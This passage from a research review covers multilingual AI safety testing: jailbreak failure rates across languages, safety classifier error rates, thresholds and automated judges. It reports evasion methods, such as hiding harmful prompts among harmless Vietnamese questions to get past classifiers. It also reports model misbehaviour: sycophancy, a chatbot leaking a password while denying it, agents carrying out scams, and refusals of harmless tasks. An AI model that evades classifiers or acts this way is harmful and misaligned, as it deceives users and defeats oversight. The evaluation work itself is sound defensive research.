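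Grok had the clearest reversal, failing on 22.0% of English prompts across its configurations but 15.4% of Javanese, 14.7% of Swahili and 12.3% of Bengali prompts. Without step-by-step reasoning, it failed on 35.4% of English prompts and 18.8% of Bengali prompts. With reasoning, the rates fell to 10.0% and 6.8%.

A model can look safe in Bengali because it doesn't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues checked for this and found signs of incomprehension in only about 2% of Grok's responses in the three low-resource languages. Removing those responses changed the failure rates by less than a percentage point. Grok's Bengali results would pass any parity test against English, even though the model failed on about one in eight Bengali requests.

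OpenAI's models often showed the expected pattern, with the most failures in Swahili or Javanese. But a model's worst language can change with the prompts. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, eight OpenAI configurations joined the group that failed most in English and eight Grok configurations left it. The group's total was again 22, this time out of 53.

Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. One possibility is that MultiJail's prompts come from English sources, and their wording is most effective in the original. The XSafety result counts against this, because most of its prompts were originally in Chinese.

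The gap between languages can also change direction depending on whether the harmful content is mainly in the text or in the image. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that accept images on about 10,000 image-text pairs in each of ten languages. When the harmful content was mainly in the text, the models failed on 44.1% of pairs in English and Chinese and 47.9% in the other eight languages. When it was mainly in the image, they failed on 34.4% in English and Chinese and 31.7% in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suggest that models often misread images containing text in those eight languages and so miss the harmful request. If so, failure rates on these images could rise as models get better at those languages.

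Individual models also departed from these averages. For both types of request, Google's Gemma 3 failed more often in English and Chinese, while Alibaba's Qwen3-VL failed more often in the other languages. A developer therefore can't use the pattern from another company's model to predict its own model's failure rate in Hausa.

### Gaps that belong to single prompts

Two low-resource languages still had the largest shares of harder prompts in the item response analysis. After setting aside the anchors, Zhang and colleagues estimated that 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. The share was between 17% and 27% in each of the other seven languages, including Bengali.

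The gaps were stable, with a correlation of about 0.89 between estimates from different sets of responses to the same prompts. But language and type of harm explained only 8.2% of the variation in the gaps. Although the largest gaps were more common for theft and weapons than for discrimination, most of the variation was specific to individual prompts. A tester who finds a weak point in Swahili therefore learns little about where the next one will be, and can find it only by testing more prompts.

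Even the list of problem prompts depends partly on the reference language. When Zhang and colleagues replaced English with another reference language, two lists of the 100 largest gaps typically shared only about 55 entries. The English reversal varied less, appearing in 19 to 22 configurations whichever reference language they used.

Models also responded less consistently in low-resource languages, where more prompts drew a safe response on some attempts and an unsafe one on others. Repeating a prompt is therefore more useful in Javanese than in English, although it can't replace new prompts. In Javanese, a test with one response per prompt is also more likely to miss a request that the model would sometimes help with.

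### Faults in the prompts

Deng and colleagues had a second group of native speakers check a sample of MultiJail's translations and aimed for a pass rate above 97%. Zhang and colleagues later asked native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali to rate all 945 translations into those languages. The raters found 40 poor or unintelligible and noticed problems in another 66, so 11% of the translations had problems.

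Some of the errors changed the meaning completely. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car became one about warming it up, and illegal drugs became medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

Errors like these can cause harmless responses to be counted as failures. The graders marked 57% of responses to the Bengali question about warming up a car as unsafe, although answering it is harmless. One such prompt can add up to 0.3 percentage points to a failure rate based on 315 prompts, and it can make a safe model fail a test that allows no failures.

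Translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in gaps, so bad translation is not the main reason that languages differ. It matters more for the largest gaps, since six of the top 50 came from translations that the raters had marked as poor or unintelligible, compared with about two expected by chance.

Good translations can also lose the meaning of the original prompt. The raters looked at 30 prompts with perfect translations and very large gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of these 12 referred to things specific to the United States, such as Social Security numbers, and others seemed less threatening in the new language.

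The English originals have faults too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. Native speakers also pointed out a prompt that a model would be right to answer helpfully, because it asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card.

XSafety's translators started from machine translations and changed 15.5% of them in a first round of proofreading and 3.4% in a second. A final check of a tenth of the data found errors in less than 1%. Two full rounds of checking are probably a reasonable minimum for a test with a 1% tolerance, because a translation error rate of a few percent is larger than the failure rate the tester wants to measure.

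### Why agreement across twelve languages was only 12.8%

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) put 500 prompts about South Asian social and political issues to ten models in each of 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Odia. They found only 12.8% agreement between translations of the same prompt, and concluded that safety training does not transfer reliably between languages.

This figure depends heavily on the definition of agreement. GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous, and a model's responses to a prompt counted as agreeing only if they received the same label in every language. But "safe" and "refusal" are both good outcomes for a harmful request, and the grading instructions listed appropriate refusals under "safe" while also giving refusals a separate label. A model that declined a request in all 12 languages could therefore count as inconsistent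 if GPT-4o labelled some of its responses "safe" and others "refusal".

Complete agreement across languages also becomes less likely as more languages are tested, even if the model is equally consistent. If each translation independently has an 84% chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, two translations will both receive it 71% of the time, but 12 will all receive it only about 12% of the time. With 100 languages, complete agreement would almost never happen.

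Chance alone would produce much less agreement than Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found. If each model's labels were shuffled at random among its responses, all 12 would match in about 1.8% of cases. Most of these matches would come from Grok-3, because 84% of its responses were labelled safe.

Grading errors could explain much of the disagreement. When human annotators checked a sample, their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. With these four labels, that means they chose the same label about 76% of the time. If GPT-4o's errors were independent, even a model that behaved identically in every language would receive 12 correct labels only about 4% of the time. The errors probably cluster on difficult prompts, which would make full agreement more common. Still, the 12.8% figure is not a reliable measure of how much the models' behaviour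 changed.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri cut responses off at 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which may have added to the problem. Models tend to need more tokens per word in languages such as Odia and Kannada, so responses in those languages would stop after fewer words, and GPT-4o could label an unfinished response as ambiguous. Both languages had unusually many ambiguous labels.

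Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also give each model a consistency score, ranging from 58% for Mistral 7B to 85% for Grok-3. These scores average 69%, so they must measure a looser kind of agreement than 12 identical labels. They are probably a better guide to how consistent the models were, but they treat safe responses and refusals as different, so they can't measure how much the rate of harmful responses varies.

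### Requests that mix languages

Many bilingual people mix languages in a single message, so a failure rate for "Spanish" also depends on how much of each request is in Spanish. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used English requests with one of two parts in Spanish or Chinese, and measured how much a model's refusal rate depended on which part was not in English.

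| Model | Spanish: difference in points (95% interval) | Chinese: difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.3 (1.6 to 9.1) | 5.3 (1.1 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek | 5.3 (1.6 to 8.9) | −0.5 (−2.6 to 1.6) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.5 (0.0 to 1.6) | 1.6 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 13.7 (8.4 to 18.9) | 2.6 (−3.2 to 8.4) |

Only Mistral's Spanish result remained significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests, and Zhou and colleagues added that model after seeing the first results. Spanish and Chinese are both high-resource languages, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

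The sample was too small to establish that two languages behave alike. Gemini's estimates for Spanish and Chinese were equal, but the 95% interval for the difference between them ran from −4.9 to 5.4 points. Zhou and colleagues started with 300 harmful requests but dropped 110 that didn't divide clearly into two parts or failed automatic checks. The dropped requests included all 45 about copyright and 17 of the 20 about chemical and biological harms, so the results provide almost no evidence about those hazards.

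### A property other than refusal

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not it is right. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured it in six open models across 38 languages. For each of 4,950 items per language, they gave the model a user's opinion and two prepared replies, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing. They counted the model as sycophantic on an item if it assigned the agreeing reply a higher average probability per token.

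| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | 5 languages nearly absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

This is the most regular resource gradient in any of these studies. The exceptions make sense because Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M were designed to handle many of the low-resource languages well. Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages, did slightly better in the low-resource group than in the high-resource group, but much worse in languages it was not designed for, such as Khmer and Lao.

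Results near 50% are harder to interpret, because a model that can't tell the two replies apart would choose the agreeing one about half the time. Some of the increase in the last column may therefore reflect a lack of understanding. That can't explain all of the increase, since several models chose agreement more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in some of these languages.

The three resource groups alone explained 32–72% of the variation between languages, depending on the model. Adding language family and script raised this to 61–91%. Features like these could greatly improve a hierarchical model's predictions, but the higher figures are probably too optimistic. With only 38 languages, adding many categories improves the fit even if they have no predictive value.

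### Which sets are large enough for a 1% tolerance

The number of prompts per language limited what each study could confirm. The table assumes that the prompts are independent and that the tester fixed the allowed number of failures in advance.

| Set | Prompts per language | Most failures allowed for a 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 190 | Too few prompts, even with no failures |
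| MultiJail, also used by Zhang and colleagues | 315 | 0 |
| IndicSafe, clearly harmful prompts only | 330 | 0 |
| XSafety | 2,800 | 19 |
| Shah and colleagues | 4,950 | 37 |
| Lingua-SafetyBench | About 10,000 | 83 |

MultiJail has barely enough prompts to support the claim in theory, and probably too few in practice. Removing the 45 prompts that GPT-5.2 classified as mostly harmless leaves 270, and zero failures on those would give an upper bound of 1.1% on the failure rate. The ten responses that Zhang and colleagues collected for each prompt don't change this. In the original study, ChatGPT failed twice in English, which puts the bound at about 2%.

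In Zhou and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini gave no unsafe responses to the 190 all-English requests. The upper bound on its rate of unsafe responses to such requests is still 1.6%, or 2.0% with the two-sided interval they report.

XSafety has enough prompts to support a claim about its whole mix, but only 200 for each of its 14 types of risk. If a model had no failures on one type, the upper bound on its failure rate for that type would be 1.5%. The sycophancy items cover only 33 topics, so they may provide less evidence than the same number of independent items would.

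The models tested on the three largest sets had failure rates far above the tolerance in most languages. ChatGPT came closest, with a 1.0% failure rate on XSafety's English prompts, but it would have needed 0.68% or less. XSafety and Lingua-SafetyBench are the only sets of harmful requests here on which a model could fail any prompts and still pass, and neither includes Swahili or Hausa.

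## Tests of safety classifiers across languages

Many developers supplement a chatbot's refusals with a safety classifier that they run on incoming messages, outgoing responses or both, and they block whatever it flags. A safety claim about every language then also depends on the classifier, which has two error rates to measure, the share of harmful text it misses and the share of harmless text it flags.

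### From a score to a decision

Most current safety classifiers are small language models. The developer compares a classifier's score, which is roughly the probability that a text is unsafe, with a threshold. Some classifiers return only a label, without a score. According to *Shieldstral* (2026), PolyGuard-Qwen, a widely used multilingual classifier, is one of these, so a developer can't adjust a threshold for Hausa.

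The same message can get different scores in different languages. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a model a message asking for the time and had it identify what the user wanted. It chose the right answer in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.9, an application would act only on the English answer. Similarly, a harmful message in Swahili can score below a safety threshold and go undetected.

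One possible reason is that models represent harm differently in different languages. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) trained simple detectors on open models' internal activations to separate safe English prompts from unsafe ones. The detectors often gave harmful Hausa and Twi prompts a low probability of being unsafe. The models were general-purpose, but developers build many safety classifiers from the same model families.

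Scores can also be too high. An early version of the classifier HaloGuard was trained on translated harmful examples but no translated harmless ones. It treated any non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe.

If Hausa scores are all lower than English ones by the same amount, a lower threshold for Hausa closes the gap in detection without flagging a larger share of harmless messages than in English. This doesn't work if the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap more in Hausa.

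The measured gap between languages also depends on the threshold. Qwen3Guard, a classifier from Alibaba, has a middle label, "controversial", which a developer can count as safe (the loose setting) or unsafe (the strict one). *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 5.2 points lower in Korean than in English on the loose setting and 3.1 points lower on the strict one.

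### The same F1 score with seven times as many misses

Those scores are F1 scores, the most common way to report a classifier's accuracy. F1 combines both kinds of error in one number:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

Suppose a tester runs a classifier on 500 English messages and 500 Hausa ones, with 100 harmful messages in each set.

| | English | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 96 | 72 |
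| Harmful messages missed | 4 | 28 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 44 | 8 |
| False-negative rate | 4% | 28% |
| False-positive rate | 11% | 2% |
| F1 | 80% | 80% |

The classifier misses seven times as many harmful messages in Hausa, but it flags so few harmless Hausa messages that the two languages have the same F1 score. F1 also changes with the share of harmful messages in the test, so scores from different test sets are hard to compare. A safety claim needs the false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful messages that the classifier misses.

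### HaloGuard on PolyGuardPrompts

Developers often test multilingual classifiers on PolyGuardPrompts, a test set from the same project as PolyGuard-Qwen. It has about 29,000 prompts with responses, spread evenly over 17 languages. Most are machine translations of English items that people then checked, and the rest come from real multilingual conversations. The set includes Hindi, Thai and Arabic but no African language apart from Arabic.

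*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware, reports both error rates on the prompts for a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026), also from Astroware, does the same for a later classifier that checks responses. Both papers break the results down by group of languages. Two of the groups each contain a single low-scoring language, Hindi in one and Thai in the other.

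| Languages | Prompts: false positives | Prompts: false negatives | Responses: false positives | Responses: false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Ten other European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% | 7.4% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 12.8% | 22.2% |

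The two classifiers have similar F1 scores in Hindi, 66.2 and 64.2, but make very different errors. The prompt classifier flags two-thirds of harmless prompts, while the response classifier misses more than a fifth of harmful responses.

On the same prompts, the classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* misses more harm in other languages than in English, roughly 20 times as much in Hindi and 30 times as much in Thai. The paper concludes that the classifier misses less harm in every other group than in English, but it compares the rates in other languages with English rates of 4.3% and 9.5%, which come from seven different benchmarks.

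A version with 4 billion parameters flagged fewer harmless prompts in Hindi (60.7%) and Thai (52.6%) but missed more harmful ones (9.3% and 12.0%). *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the errors to the training data, in which only 28.7% of examples in Indian languages and 30.1% of those in Southeast Asian languages were harmful, compared with 45.4% in English. But the classifier did much better in the European languages and in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the harmful shares were even lower (26.7% and 25.4%), so the cause is still unclear.

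The results for responses may be too favourable because the test influenced the training. Lenin and colleagues trained the classifier in two stages, and the second used new examples modelled on its failures on the test set, PolyGuardPrompts. None of the test items themselves were in the training data. The average false-negative rate fell from 31.7% to 7.5% after the second stage, but some of that improvement might not carry over to a fresh test set.

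### What correcting the labels changed

Some of a classifier's apparent misses are labelling errors in the test. Astroware's team reviewed 1,420 of the prompt classifier's failures on English benchmarks and judged that the benchmark label was wrong in 51.5% of them. For example, the benchmarks had labelled requests such as "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. About 77% of the false negatives were labelling errors, but only 3% of the false positives were. With corrected labels, the smaller classifier's false-negative rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, and its false-positive rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

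The reviewers examined only cases where the classifier disagreed with the label, so their corrections could only make the classifier look better. They would never have found a harmful prompt that both the classifier and the label had marked as safe. They also judged the labels against Astroware's own safety policy. A fairer correction would review a random sample of all the items, including those where the classifier agreed with the label.

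The team corrected labels only in the English benchmarks, so the rates for Hindi and Thai still include any labelling errors. When a benchmark is translated, a wrong English label is carried into every language. If 2% of the items labelled harmful are actually harmless, a perfect classifier would appear to miss about six out of 299 and would fail a test that allows no misses.

### Agreement between English and other languages

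Another way to test a classifier is to check whether it gives the same verdict on a message and its translation. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, call the share of matching verdicts cross-lingual consistency. Their classifier, MrGuard, writes a short explanation before each verdict. They trained it in English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, then compared its verdicts on English XSafety prompts with its verdicts on the same prompts in the other four training languages and three new ones. They report that consistency improved, especially on unsafe prompts, although they had not trained the classifier to be consistent. They published the values only as a chart.

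A classifier can have high consistency, or parity, across languages and still miss a lot of harm. Consistency also doesn't show which language the classifier does worse in. In the example above, where it misses 4% of harmful messages in English and 28% in Hausa, agreement on parallel harmful messages would be between 68% and 76%, and swapping the two miss rates would not change that. Consistency is mainly useful for planning how many parallel prompts a parity test needs.

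Yang and colleagues' F1 scores on MultiJail are more informative. They treat every prompt in that set as harmful, so false positives are impossible and the false-negative rate is 1 − F1/(2 − F1). The table gives the approximate false-negative rates.

| Classifier | Missed in languages MrGuard was trained on | Missed in Swahili, Italian and Korean |
|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 5% | 7% |
| GuardReasoner | 15% | 36% |
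| Llama Guard 3 | 35% | 40% |
| WildGuard | 40% | 66% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 64% | 89% |

MrGuard's F1 of 96.2 in the second group means that it misses about one harmful prompt in 14. The test can't measure how many harmless messages the classifier would block in those languages.

A classifier that works on each language separately can fail when a message mixes languages. When Yang and colleagues placed harmful prompts between harmless questions in Vietnamese, the share that Llama Guard 3 missed rose from 37% to about 95%. The share that MrGuard missed rose from 7% to about 14%.

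### Independent comparisons with low-resource languages

Classifiers trained mainly on English can fail badly in other languages. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports that on RTP-LX, a dataset of toxic and harmless text, WildGuard had an F1 of 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. PolyGuard-Qwen, which had multilingual training, scored 91.2 in English and 84.9 in Arabic.

The newest broad comparison is from November 2026. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 open models that return a probability for each possible answer, on 17 kinds of task in 14 languages. Content safety was one of the tasks. For each model they set a confidence threshold at which 5% of the accepted English answers were wrong, then used it unchanged in the other languages. The average error rate among accepted answers rose to:

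- 6.2% to 6.9% in Malay, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Chinese
- 7.6% in Arabic, 8.2% in Thai and 8.7% in Hindi
- 9.4% in Swahili and 10.0% in Tamil

The figures above combine all the tasks. On the safety tasks, accuracy was 4.3 points lower on average outside English, but the models' confidence was only 1.3 points lower, so it often did not reflect their lower reliability. Safety accuracy was 15 points lower in Swahili than in English, but only 5 points lower in Tamil. This difference probably has more to do with how the test was translated than with the languages, because people translated the Swahili toxicity items and a language model translated the Tamil ones.

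Du and colleagues checked this on two other benchmarks by giving the models both a human translation and a language model's translation of the same items. The models scored higher on the machine translations in all 23 benchmark-language pairs. On one reading test, the gap between Tamil and English was 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 with machine translations. A developer who translates a safety test with a language model may therefore measure less than half of the real gap.

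In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (October 2026), Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 19 safety classifiers that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, and reported both error rates. They translated only the user's request and left everything else in English, so any change in the verdicts beyond random variation came from the language of the request. The table shows how much each rate changed from English, in percentage points, for some of the models.

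| Model | Error | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | False negatives | +3.1 | +4.5 | +4.3 | +3.7 | +7.4 |
| | False positives | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Safiron 8B | False negatives | +0.6 | +1.4 | +3.4 | +2.8 | +3.1 |
| | False positives | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | False negatives | 0.0 | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.7 |
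| | False positives | +4.7 | +0.1 | +4.1 | −0.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Smaller models tended to miss more unsafe actions, and mid-sized models tended to block more safe actions. Gemini's verdicts were perfectly stable because they did not depend on the user's request. They were exactly the same when the researchers removed it. The test had 352 unsafe actions, but the whole set came from only 58 user requests, so a change of zero is weaker evidence than it would be with 352 independent cases.

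### How many harmful items a test needs

Only harmful items provide information about the false-negative rate. If a test has 500 items per language, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier catches all 100, the upper bound on the share of harmful items it misses is still 3.0%. The other 400 items help only to estimate the false-positive rate.

To show that a classifier misses no more than 1% of harmful items, a tester needs at least 299 harmful items per language, or about 1,500 items per language if a fifth are harmful. PolyGuardPrompts has 1,709 responses in each language, but only 16.6% are harmful, or about 284. Even if a classifier caught all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be slightly above 1%, so this set of 29,000 items can't confirm the 1% tolerance for responses in any single language. For prompts, the published rates imply that about 43% are harmful, or roughly 735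 per language. HaloGuard missed about two of these in English, which puts the upper bound on its English miss rate at about 0.9%.

Harmful messages that a classifier misses are hard to find in real traffic. Suppose 1% of a million Hausa messages are harmful, and a classifier misses 5% of those while flagging 2% of the harmless ones. About 970,000 messages get through, of which 500 are harmful. A reviewer who read 2,000 of these would find about one harmful message. Reviewing only flagged messages takes less work but can't reveal any misses. Testers therefore usually have to write or translate harmful items.

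### The cost of a threshold for each language

A developer can set a separate threshold for each language, but tuning each one also takes labelled data. If the tester tries several thresholds and reports the best result on the same data, the error rates will look too low. Using separate sets of 299 harmful items for tuning and testing requires 598 harmful items per language, or 11,960 for 20 languages, and each set also needs harmless items.

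A threshold that just meets its target on the tuning data often misses it on new data. Yao and colleagues tested this by sending three commercial models 1,000 voice-assistant requests in each of 51 languages. They used half the requests to choose a threshold for each language so that no more than 5% of the accepted answers were wrong. On the other half, the error rate exceeded 5% about half the time.

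They also tried a stricter procedure that accepts a threshold only if there is 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%. With 300 labelled requests per language, it found an acceptable threshold in 63%, 55% and 11% of cases for the three models. With 500, it found one in 87%, 78% and 18% of cases. Lowering the error limit to 1% would require several times as many labelled requests.

*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) concludes that 100 to 200 labels per language are enough. Its method guarantees its 90% target only on average over many possible tuning sets. That may be acceptable for sorting news articles, but a developer making a safety claim needs confidence in the particular threshold they will use. The labeled examples also have to resemble the real messages. When the tuning and test data came from the official development and test portions of one African-language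 dataset, the success rate in Moroccan Arabic fell to about 80%.

A tester can avoid the second set of harmful messages by fixing the tuning rule in advance. The tester scores 299 randomly chosen harmful Hausa messages and sets the threshold at the lowest score. If more than 1% of all harmful messages scored below that threshold, the chance of drawing 299 without one of them would be less than 5%. The tuning data therefore provide the same bound as a separate test. With 773 messages, the tester can use the fourth-lowest score instead, which makes the threshold less sensitive to a single unusual message. However, the threshold may be so low that the classifier blocks a large share of harmless messages, and the tester needs harmless messages to measure that share.

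Lowering a classifier's threshold can't restore its ability to tell harmful messages from harmless ones. Du and colleagues found a similar limit when they reset thresholds to restore 95% accuracy among accepted answers. The models could then answer only 60% of the Tamil items, compared with 85% of the English ones.

### Translating into English first

A developer could instead translate every message into English and use one classifier with one threshold. Yao and colleagues tried this with their voice-assistant requests. Before translation, among requests that the models interpreted correctly in both languages, the English version cleared the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often than the Swahili version. After translation, the gap was 0.8 to 1.4 points. But the error rate among accepted Swahili requests rose for two of the three models, in one case from 4.0% to 6.1%.

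Translating messages into English could avoid tuning a threshold for each language, but each language would still need testing. A harmful Hausa message can get through because the translator lost its meaning or because the classifier missed the English version. If the classifier misses 0.5% of correctly translated messages, the translator can ruin only about another 0.5% before the system exceeds a 1% tolerance. Showing that the translator stays within this limit would take 598 checked translations without a failure. Testing the translator and classifier together takes only 299 harmful Hausa messages, the same number as testing a classifier that reads Hausa directly.

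Translators can also fail. When Astroware used language models to translate its training data, refusals typically removed 5% to 20% of the harmful examples in a language, and one model's Yoruba output often repeated words over and over. In a deployed system, a translator might respond to a dangerous request with a polite refusal instead of a translation, and the classifier would then classify the refusal as harmless and let the request through. The developer should treat a refusal to translate as a reason to flag the original message.

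Another language model may not be able to check the translations either. In a pilot with 30 harmful Amharic prompts, Astroware's automatic checker rejected 29 translations that a manual review found accurate. The team then turned the checker off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

Test sets that began in English make this approach look better than it is, because translating a prompt back may recover the original. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, 18.4% of the translations matched the original English request exactly, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing. The gap also narrowed for the other translations, so recovered originals don't explain the whole effect. For a safety claim about Hausa, the 299 harmful messages should be ones that Hausa speakers wrote themselves.

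## Human checks of automated judges in each language

The formulas for upper confidence bounds assume that every response has the right grade. Kaplan says that automated judges are the dominant approach to grading and that evaluators usually use them without analysing their errors. If a judge flags nothing in 299 Hausa responses, the chatbot may have answered safely every time, or the judge may have missed unsafe answers.

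A judge's accuracy consists of its sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity, the share of safe responses that it passes. Both can vary between languages, and measuring them in each language requires people who read it.

### A joint test in ten languages

The government AI safety institutes' joint test, which Vij and colleagues describe, includes one of the most detailed human checks of an automated judge. The institutes, which published their report in June 2025, translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

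The full set had 251 jailbreaking prompts, 148 about privacy, and 100 each about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The smaller Cantonese set had no jailbreaking prompts. The institutes analysed one run per language. A third model judged the responses, and human graders then checked them.

The human graders found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, averaged over the languages. Acceptance rates were slightly lower in most languages than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English rate. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable responses to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, the acceptance rate was lower in English than in other languages, about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the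 other.

The judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages:

| Language | Disagreement between judge and humans |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The order of the languages by disagreement doesn't follow the amount of text in each one. Japanese is well resourced and had the most disagreement, while Swahili had 5% or less.

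The judge's most common error was to accept a warning as enough when the chatbot then gave harmful information anyway. Some errors were simpler. In one French test, the chatbot had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it couldn't reveal the password but that the password was not "Delta012". This disclosed the password, but the judge recorded the secret as safe.

These percentages are a rough guide at best. The French team reports that the judge and humans disagreed in only 3% of cases about whether a response was acceptable, and in 8% about whether it was a refusal. The 8.3% in the table may therefore be mostly disagreement about refusals, which matters less for safety.

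The human grades were also uncertain. Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu each had a single grader. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. The Japanese team could see the judge's verdicts while grading, which probably raised the agreement between their grades and the judge's.

### How a judge can agree 95% of the time and miss most failures

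For 400 of the Japanese prompts, Japan's institute published the full counts for both models.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found by human graders | 81 | 30 |
| Failures the judge flagged | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
| Safe responses the judge flagged | 0 of 319 | 0 of 370 |
| Failure rate according to humans | 20.3% | 7.5% |
| Failure rate according to the judge | 10.3% | 2.8% |
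| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |

The judge missed more than half of all the failures, yet it agreed with the human graders at least 90% of the time. It missed a larger share of the second model's failures but agreed with the graders more often on that model, because most of the model's responses were safe and the judge passed all of those.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that when one label dominates, raw agreement can make judges look much more consistent than they are. It recommends measures that correct for chance, such as Cohen's kappa. For the Japanese counts, kappa is 0.62 and 0.52, compared with 0.64 in Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's test. These values are less flattering than raw agreement, but they still don't show that the judge was missing half the failures.

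Some newer judges look better. Shi and colleagues had people check 3,840 responses in ten languages and found 93.4% agreement with GPT-5. The models in that study failed on roughly 40% of prompts. If the checked responses had a similar share of failures, GPT-5 caught at least 83% of them, even if every disagreement was a missed failure. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 in Hindi, 0.84 in Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. A developer with a safer chatbot can't assume a judge will be as sensitive, because the chatbot's remaining failures may be subtler.

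### Judging AI agents in nine languages

The institutes' next joint exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. In each language, two agents each attempted 156 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and some were harmless requests that an agent could carry out in an unsafe way.

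The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and averaged 46%. The smaller one passed between 14% and 35% and averaged 23%. Some failures involved no harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't operate the tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed in these ways.

Two models judged the agents. This time the institutes kept the models' verdicts off the main grading sheet to avoid influencing the human graders. The larger judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language. The smaller judge, whose developer claims support only for English, disagreed on 23% to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, and such judges "cannot currently reliably replace human evaluators", according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute.

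Disagreement was highest overall in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. But the Australian team that graded the Mandarin responses reports higher figures, including 65% for the smaller judge on leaks, so the ranking is uncertain.

The judges sometimes graded the same behaviour differently in different languages. In one task, both agents carried out a payment scam in English and in Telugu. The smaller judge marked this as a failure in English and a pass in Telugu. Such errors can create a gap between languages or hide one. Suppose a chatbot fails on 4% of English prompts and 8% of Hausa prompts, and the judge catches 90% of the English failures but only 45% of the Hausa ones. The measured failure rate is 3.6% in both languages, so the chatbot passes a parity test.

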